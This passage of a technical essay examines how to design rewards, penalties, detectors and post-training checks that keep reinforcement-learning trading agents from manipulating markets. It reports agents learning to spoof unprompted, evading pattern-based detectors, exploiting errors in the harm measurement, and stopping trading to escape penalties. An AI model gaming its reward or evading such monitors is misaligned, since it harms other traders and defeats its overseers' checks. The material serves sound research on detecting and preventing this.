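| Spread | 4 cents | 5 cents | 4 cents | 6 cents |
| Depth | 1,000 shares | 800 shares | 1,000 shares | 700 shares |
| Double test | | Passes | | Fails |

Measuring over a longer period isn't always stricter. A trader with good news who bluffs by selling for ten minutes and then buys may fail a test that covers those ten minutes but pass one that covers the whole day. Closing-price manipulation can almost disappear from a daily average. If it moves a share's price by a dollar for the last ten seconds of a six-and-a-half-hour day, the average error rises by only 0.04 cents, even though contracts worth millions may depend on that final price.

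The measurement should therefore continue until the agent's effect on prices has disappeared, with separate figures for shorter periods and for any price that other contracts use. The developer has to choose these periods before training. Otherwise, the developer could easily pick a period in which a profitable agent happens to pass.

### Adaptation, copies and small harms

As with the response gain, developers should measure harm both with other traders' rules fixed and after those traders have adapted. Adaptation can reduce the harm, as in Hanson and Oprea's model, or greatly increase it, as when traders gave up on the order book. Only the measurement with fixed rules clearly reflects the agent's own conduct.

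The number of agents matters because developers may sell the same agent to thousands of customers. Byrd found that bigger false orders did more harm to traders who read the order book, but only up to a limit. If adding copies of an agent has a similar effect, one copy might widen the spread by a tenth of a cent, which looks negligible, while 20 copies widen it by two cents. If two cents is the limit, removing one of a hundred copies leaves the spread unchanged, so each copy again looks harmless. The developer therefore has to compare a market with all the copies to a market with none.

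Someone also has to decide how much harm is too much, and statistical significance is a poor guide. With 20,000 pairs of simulations, even a trivial change may be significant. In the laboratory, the manipulator's extra effect on pricing error in the last ten seconds was 5.5 units, on top of the 4.8 units throughout the period. This extra effect was not significant, because the data were compatible with anything from a small improvement to about 12 units of extra error. That result does not show that there was no extra harm, which matters especially because manipulators did much of their buying in those ten seconds. It is better to set the largest acceptable harm in advance and clear the agent only if the whole range of plausible values lies below it.

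For liquidity, the developer can express that limit in money. If an agent widens the spread by one cent and other people trade a million shares a day by accepting quotes, they pay an extra half cent per share, or $5,000 a day. That may be a lot for an agent that makes $1,000. Pricing errors are harder to express in money, because the cost depends on which investments and contracts rely on the price.

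## Turning the split into a reward

If a developer can estimate an agent's response gain by rerunning the market with everyone else's reactions frozen, they can include the estimate in the reward. Let V be the agent's profit and D its response gain. Then V − D is what the same orders would have earned if nobody had reacted to them. The four rewards below are untested worked examples. In the closest published experiments, researchers penalised something easier to measure, such as gains on holdings or a pattern of orders that looked like spoofing.

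### Subtracting the response gain

The simplest reward is

V − wD

where the developer chooses the weight w. Take the agent that earns $5 by selling honestly and $9 by selling while it displays a false buy order, with a response gain of $4. The false order brings a reward of 9 − 4w, which is less than $5 only if w is above 1. If the frozen run accidentally lets through a quarter of the other traders' reaction, the developer measures D as $3, and w then has to be above 4/3.

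A high weight reduces the reward of honest agents. Suppose a market maker earns $12, of which $6 comes from customers who react to its good prices. Its reward falls to $6 when w is 1 and to $4 when w is 4/3. This matters more if it changes the prices the agent quotes. The market maker in an earlier example sold 1,000 shares at $10.03 and made $30, with a response gain of $18. Suppose it could instead sell 400 shares at the existing best ask of $10.05 and make $20, with no response gain. It would choose the lower price if rewarded on profit alone, but the higher one with any weight above 0.56, so training against manipulation would have led it to charge customers more.

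The formula also goes wrong for informed traders, whose response gain is negative. Subtracting a negative number adds to the reward, so the agent earns a bonus for pushing the price against itself. In Kyle's example, with news worth $2 a share and a price impact of a tenth of a cent per share, the expected reward for buying x shares is

2x − 0.001(1 − w)x²

This reward is largest at x = 1,000/(1 − w). When w is 0, the agent buys 1,000 shares and expects to make $1,000. When w is 0.5, it buys 2,000, which raises the price by the full $2 and leaves no profit. When w is 0.75, it buys 4,000 and expects to lose $8,000. When w is 1 or more, every extra share adds to the reward, so there is no best amount to buy. Stopping the false order requires a weight above 1, so no single weight works for both agents.

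### Charging only for gains

The obvious repair is to subtract D only when it is positive:

V − w·max(D, 0)

The informed trader's reward is then its ordinary profit, and it buys 1,000 shares. The penalty on the false order stays the same. When w is 1, this reward is the lower of the agent's profit with reactions and its profit without them. Mani would get −$1,000, the result with the quotes frozen.

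The reward still penalizes the market maker with good prices. It also penalizes the investor with correct information who sells early, unless the developer penalizes D only when the reactions move the price further from the asset's value. Under that condition, an agent whose false orders only make its sales more likely would also avoid the penalty.

Losses on some orders can also hide gains on others. An agent that loses $1,000 to price impact while buying on news, and then makes $400 with false orders, has a response gain of −$600 for the day and receives no penalty. Measuring D separately for each group of orders would catch the $400 gain, but the developer has to decide which orders belong together. In a bluff, the first few orders lose money and the later ones profit from the confusion, so the grouping could determine whether the agent is penalized.

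Noise is another difficulty. Random differences between the two runs cancel out on average when the developer subtracts all of D, but not when only positive values count. Suppose the estimate of D follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $10. With a weight w of 1, an honest agent whose true response gain is zero is still penalized an average of $4 per run, and the agent with the false order is penalized $6.30. The gap between them is $2.30 instead of $4, so w has to be above 1.7. Averaging D over 24 pairs of runs before applying the penalty lowers that figure to about 1.25. The agent may also learn to reduce the noise, and therefore the penalty, by trading less.

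### Training as if nobody reacted

A third option is to reward the agent with V − D, its profit in the frozen market. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed a general form of this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of an agent's environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate changes. One of their examples is an asset's market price, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal. A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an agent's actions that don't pass through the delicate part.

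In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but somebody is standing on the short route, and the agent can push that person into the river. An agent trained on ordinary reward pushes the person and collects 10. Under the path-specific objective, the developer calculates every reward as if the person were still standing there, whatever the agent has done. The short route then earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, though, the agent notices and takes the short route.

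The developer has to choose what to assume about the delicate part. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate what would have happened under a trustworthy default policy. Simpler options are to use a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or to leave it as it was. For a trading agent, the three options might mean assuming the prices that would have followed if it had done nothing, a random price path, or the price at the moment it acted. The assumed value must not depend on the agent's action, or the incentive comes back.

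Applied to the price in Kyle's model, this method fails badly, because the agent buys as many shares as it can. At 10,000 shares its reward is $20,000, but in a market that reacted, it would raise the price by $10 and lose $80,000. Farquhar and colleagues call the missing condition stability. Removing an agent's incentive to influence something makes the agent safe only if it is unlikely to do damage by accident, and any large order moves a price. They found a milder version of the problem in a simulated recommendation system. Removing the incentive to change users' tastes slowed the change with little loss of accuracy, but tastes still drifted, as they did even when the system recommended articles at random.

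An agent trained on recorded order books learns under much the same objective, because recorded traders can't react to its orders. Position limits keep it from buying indefinitely. Spooner and Savani limited their market maker to positions of 10,000 shares, long or short, and to orders of 1,000, which they considered too small to move the price much.

Freezing less of the market may work better. Suppose the developer lets quotes respond to the agent's trades but not to orders it displays and cancels. Kyle's trader then buys 1,000 shares again, and the false buy order adds nothing. But Mani's purchases are all real trades, so Mani's method would still be profitable. A market maker's customers also need to see its better prices, so the simulator has to let traders react to a displayed price without drawing conclusions about value from it. That is possible with programmed traders that keep an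 explicit estimate of value, but a neural network that generates the whole order flow may have no such estimate to freeze.

The table compares the first three rewards, with w at 1.5 where it applies.

| Agent | Profit V | Response gain D | V − 1.5D | V − 1.5·max(D, 0) | Reactions frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest seller | $5 | $0 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Seller with a false order | $9 | $4 | $3 | $3 | $5 |
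| Honest market maker | $12 | $6 | $3 | $3 | $6 |
| Informed buyer, 1,000 shares | $1,000 | −$1,000 | $2,500 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Informed buyer, 2,000 shares | $0 | −$4,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $4,000 |

Only the reward that penalizes gains alone ranks the honest seller above the dishonest one and the sensible buyer above the reckless one. It is probably the best starting point, despite its effect on the market maker.

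Path-specific objectives are connected to legal tests of purpose. Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it obtain reward. If the developer removes every path from the price to the reward, an agent that is optimal for that reward can't, in this sense, intend to move the price. This might matter in court, because Byrd points out that official guidance on the American ban on spoofing excludes merely reckless trading, so spoofing that an agent learned by accident may not be a violation. Anyone who bought shares at a price the agent had unintentionally driven up by $10 would still have overpaid.

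### Penalising harm to the market

The fourth reward ignores where the profit came from. To apply Kyle and Viswanathan's double test, the developer penalises the smaller of the harms to price accuracy and liquidity:

V − c·max(0, min(a, b))

Here a is the rise in pricing error that the agent causes, divided by the largest rise the developer would accept, b is the same ratio for the spread, and c is an amount in dollars. An informed buyer who makes prices more accurate has a negative a, and a pension fund whose sales help narrow spreads has a negative b, so neither pays anything.

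But an agent can escape the whole penalty by repairing only the smaller harm. Suppose c is $2,000, and an agent makes $9,000 while causing ten times the acceptable pricing error and exactly the acceptable rise in the spread. The smaller ratio is 1, so the penalty is $2,000 and the reward is $7,000. If the agent then spends $500 posting tighter quotes that return the spread to its original level, the penalty disappears and the reward rises to $8,500, even though the pricing error is unchanged.

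Penalising the larger harm, or the sum of the two, would close this gap but would also penalise the informed buyer for widening the spread. A better addition might be a separate limit on each harm, set high enough that ordinary informed trading rarely reaches it.

Learning from this reward would also be slow. The agent receives one measurement of the whole market for possibly hundreds of orders, so it needs many repetitions to learn which orders caused the damage. The response gain has the same drawback if the developer calculates it once per run. Calculating it separately for 200 orders, with 24 pairs of simulations each, would take 4,800 pairs per training run.

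### Shaping that cannot remove manipulation

Developers often add terms to a reward just to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which additions leave the best policy unchanged. The developer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), known as its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, its reward increases by

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

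where γ is the discount on later rewards. Over a run of T steps, the discounted additions come to

γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero at the end, the total is −Φ(s_0), which depends only on where the agent started. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so the best one is still the best. The result also holds in games between several learners, where additions of this kind leave the equilibria unchanged.

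A developer who wants to remove a profitable manipulation therefore can't do it this way. Suppose the potential is −$10 whenever the agent has a large order on display and zero otherwise. Without discounting, the agent loses $10 of reward when it posts a false order and gets $10 back when it cancels, and the order still adds $4 to its profit.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any addition without this form changes the best policy in some environment. A penalty on manipulation is meant to change the best policy, but the new policy may not be the one the developer intended. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because it earned reward for riding towards a goal and lost none for riding away from it.

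Potentials can affect what an agent learns before training ends. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some learners, potentials have the same effect as different starting estimates of what each action is worth. An agent that starts with a low estimate for displaying large orders may take longer to learn that spoofing is profitable, but with enough training it would still learn this.

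The theorem also explains why an agent can profit by pushing up the midpoint just before a run ends. When its holding is valued at the midpoint, its reward at each step is its cash flow plus the change in the holding's value. Without discounting, adding this change is potential-based shaping, with the holding's value as the potential. It is harmless if the agent ends the run with no shares. Otherwise the final potential isn't zero, and it counts toward the agent's total reward.

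### Paying more for the spread than for holdings

Spooner and Savani were trying to stop speculation, not manipulation, when they changed a market maker's reward in 2018. If the agent holds q shares and the midpoint changes by Δm, their reward is

spread captured + qΔm − max(0, ηqΔm)

With η at 0.6, the agent keeps 40% of each gain on its holding but bears all of each loss. This discourages holding shares even when the price has no trend. If the agent holds 1,000 shares and the midpoint's moves have a standard deviation of one cent per step, it forgoes an average of about $2.40 in gains per step.

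They compared this reward with plain profit on ten stocks, testing each agent on 40 days that came after its training data. Dampening the gains made daily profit steadier on all ten, but raised the average on only five. On HSBC, a daily loss of 124,500 times the average spread became a gain of 138,800 times, and the standard deviation of daily profit fell by more than 90%. When they dampened gains and losses equally, profit became more erratic on nine of the ten stocks. Their final agent, which also used more information about the market, held an average of 104 HSBC shares, compared with 2,678 for a simple strategy with fixed quotes.

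Dampening would do little to discourage manipulation. The seller with the false order makes $5 from the spread and $4 from its holding, so with η at 0.6 its reward is $6.60, still more than the $5 it would get by trading honestly. Only an η above 1 would make it prefer honesty. Even that wouldn't help if the false order earned money by making a sale more likely, because all of that money would count as spread.

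Later researchers mostly kept the aim of controlling risk. The reward in *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books* (2023) adds dampened profit to the price advantage on each trade and subtracts a penalty for large holdings. Zimmer and Costa (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control*, also dampened gains on holdings. Almost all the rewards in the recent studies they reviewed combined profit with a penalty for holding inventory, liquidating it, or both. Such penalties are aimed at the agent's own risk and don't measure how its orders affect other traders. They don't always control that risk well. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in a comparison over 150 trading sessions, an agent trained with Spooner and Savani's reward was profitable but managed its holdings poorly.

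A penalty for holdings can also stop an agent from trading at all, since an agent that never trades avoids it. The market maker in *JaxMARL-HFT* (2025) was trained on Spooner and Savani's reward and most often chose not to trade, especially when its holdings incurred a further penalty. Lejmi (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, reports a rate of between 61.1% and 97.7% across three training runs. When Lejmi removed the option of not trading, the agent quoted prices so far from the market that nobody accepted them. Agents can also stop trading without such a penalty. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (2026), the agent with a penalty for large holdings and low cash earned more than the one without it, which appeared to have stopped trading for long periods.

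Lejmi controlled holdings with rules instead of the reward. One rule sets a fixed limit on the position, and another allows an agent with large losses only to close what it already holds. Lejmi also split the market maker's job between two agents, a quoter and a risk manager, and trained them on records from Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts on future events. The quoter's reward is the spread, and the risk manager's is the gains and losses on holdings, minus the cost of closing them.

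Because this arrangement rewards each agent for one category of profit, an agent can gain from a trade that loses money for the pair. Suppose the quoter sells a share for three cents more than the midpoint to a buyer with good news, and the midpoint then rises by five cents. Together the agents have lost two cents, but the quoter has earned three and has an incentive to do it again. Lejmi's remedy is to give each agent 1 − λ times its own earnings plus λ/2 times the joint total. In this example the quoter gets 3 − 4λ cents, so the sale lowers its total reward only if λ exceeds 0.75.

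Dividing the job worked poorly on its own, but Lejmi found that adjustments like this one improved the results substantially. Lejmi did not establish that any version had a positive average result on new markets, and trained each version only once.

Another of Lejmi's adjustments would be risky in a market where traders react to the agent's orders. It adds or subtracts reward according to how the midpoint moves after each of the quoter's trades, to discourage selling just before a rise. If an agent placed a false buy order, sold, and then canceled the order, the midpoint would fall right after the sale and the agent would receive extra reward.

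### Penalising orders that look like spoofing

To tackle manipulation directly, Byrd first cut the trading records from the simulations with a programmed spoofer into sequences of twenty actions. About 3% of the 2.6 million sequences came from the spoofer. Byrd then trained a neural network to recognise the spoofer's sequences using only whether each action placed or canceled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. On about 520,000 test sequences, the network raised 36 false alarms and missed one spoofing sequence.

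Byrd then trained an agent by Q-learning, with profit minus a small cost per order as its reward, and it learned to spoof without any encouragement. To prevent this, Byrd changed the reward r for closing a profitable position to

r′ = r(1 − Θ)

where Θ runs from 0 to 1 and is the network's score for how much the agent's last twenty actions resemble spoofing. In another version, called reranking, the score makes the agent less likely to choose an action that would look like spoofing. The table gives average daily results in dollars. The restricted agent can only buy, sell or wait, and the order-book traders are the ten fast traders who predict prices from displayed orders.

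| Agent | Average Θ | Agent's profit | Order-book traders' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Free to spoof | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Changed reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| Reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the two guided agents earned high profits without learning to spoof. They did much less damage than the agent free to spoof, but they made about 50 times as much as the restricted agent, and the order-book traders also lost nearly 50 times as much. The guided agents may have found a milder way to mislead those traders, which the network scored as normal. Or being able to post limit orders may have given them honest opportunities the restricted agent didn't have. Rerunning the market with the order-book traders' reactions frozen would help show which explanation is right. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit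 only what the network recognises.

The formula is also too lenient. At the average score of 0.755, an agent that spoofs keeps about a quarter of its profit, or roughly $15,000 a day, compared with $405 for the restricted agent. The score would have to exceed 0.993 for spoofing to earn less than the restricted agent does. Subtracting a multiple of D can turn a profitable violation into a loss, but this penalty never can, because it is a percentage of the profit.

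A penalty based on recognising patterns also gives the agent a reason to look for patterns the detector misses. Nandi and colleagues ran an automated search that maximised D minus a large penalty for each alert. The search found strategies that kept much of the gain and raised no alerts in the simulated tests.

### Limits instead of penalties

Byrd recommended combining several detectors. Kurshan and colleagues, including Byrd, have since proposed compliance modules that run alongside each trading model and enforce limits within milliseconds. Firms could also train the models with these modules, and replace the modules when rules change.

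Nandi and colleagues tested limits of this kind on two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which they instructed to trade but did not train. In the market-making task, the only alerts came from the models accidentally trading with themselves. The limits prevented all of these, but also reduced Sonnet's completed purchases and sales by about 15%. Of the 89 orders the limits rejected, 63 broke a rule against quoting at too many prices, and only nine exceeded the cap on total displayed size. So most of the reduction in trading came from a rule that a developer could relax without changing the cap.

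A developer can also set a limit during training by choosing the largest acceptable average D instead of choosing the weight w. The weight then rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. This avoids guessing w, but the agent can still spoof in some runs if its average stays low enough. Suppose the limit is $1 and a false order has a response gain of $4. The agent uses false orders until the weight passes 1, trades honestly until the weight drops below 1, and then starts again. It can spoof in a quarter of its runs and still meet the limit. A limit on each run would prevent that, though noise in the estimate of D would sometimes make an honest run appear to break it.

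### Checks after training

A low penalty at the end of training may mean that the agent trades without manipulating the market, exploits an error in the measurement, or has stopped trading. The developer can find out which by freezing the policy, so that it no longer learns, and running it through tests that were not used in training.

If adding the penalty reduces D from $4 to zero but total profit stays at $9, the agent now earns that $4 in a way D doesn't count. It may have found an honest way to earn it, or its false orders may now make sales more likely without moving the quotes. The frozen run would show no response gain in the second case, because it fills the same sales automatically. A run that removes the canceled orders and lets the simulator decide again which sales go through would reveal the effect, because the agent would sell less.

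Errors in the estimate of D are harder to guard against, because training favours whichever orders have the largest errors. Suppose one false order earns an extra $4 and the developer measures its response gain as $3, while another earns an extra $3 but its gain is measured as only 50 cents. A weight of 1.5 makes the first order less attractive than honest selling, but the second still has a reward of $7.25, against $5 for honest selling. The weight would have to exceed 6 to deter the second order, which would push the honest market maker's reward below −$24. A better safeguard is to build a second estimate of D in a different way and keep it out of training. If the two estimates diverge during training, the agent is probably exploiting errors in the first.

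Detectors need the same separation. Nandi and colleagues prove that if a limit stops an agent from displaying more than twice the usual quantity, an alert that requires three times the usual quantity can never go off. The absence of alerts then provides no information about the agent's conduct or the detector's accuracy.

When liquidity is lost, the number of trades falls. An agent that hardly trades has a response gain near zero, so the developer should report D per share traded alongside total D. Counting quotes isn't enough, since Lejmi's agent kept quoting at prices where nobody would trade. The developer should also compare how often customers accept the agent's quotes, and what they pay, with the same figures for an agent trained on profit alone. A fall in both D and trading volume suggests that the penalty has reduced honest trading as well as manipulation.

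Finally, the developer should run the agent in markets that react differently. In Nandi and colleagues' simulator, one fixed pattern of false orders had a response gain of 12.1 units per session when the price reacted strongly, 5.9 with a reaction fitted to Microsoft's order book, 4.3 with Intel's and 0.5 with Apple's. They attribute the gap between Apple and the other two to how they converted real spreads into the simulator's units. A developer who tested only the Apple version might clear a manipulative agent because of a scaling decision. They also found that in ABIDES, where the reaction comes from other programs, a display six times as large moved the price no further after one second. A simulator whose reaction keeps growing with size would exaggerate the response gain from large orders and may penalise large market makers too heavily.

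An honest market maker and a spoofer may both earn more when other traders react more strongly, so the developer should look at the agent's orders as well as its profit. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) tested for collusion by freezing ten pairs of trained agents, forcing one agent in each pair to make a single unexpected trade, and comparing the other's later trades with what it would otherwise have done. A developer could adapt this test by making other traders ignore one of the agent's large displayed orders. An agent that wanted the order to trade has little reason to cancel it just because the quotes haven't moved. If the agent cancels anyway and postpones its sale until a later display gets a reaction, it was probably posting the orders to get that reaction. An agent trained in a frozen market may have the opposite fault: when reactions are turned back on, it buys far too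 much and its profit turns into a large loss.
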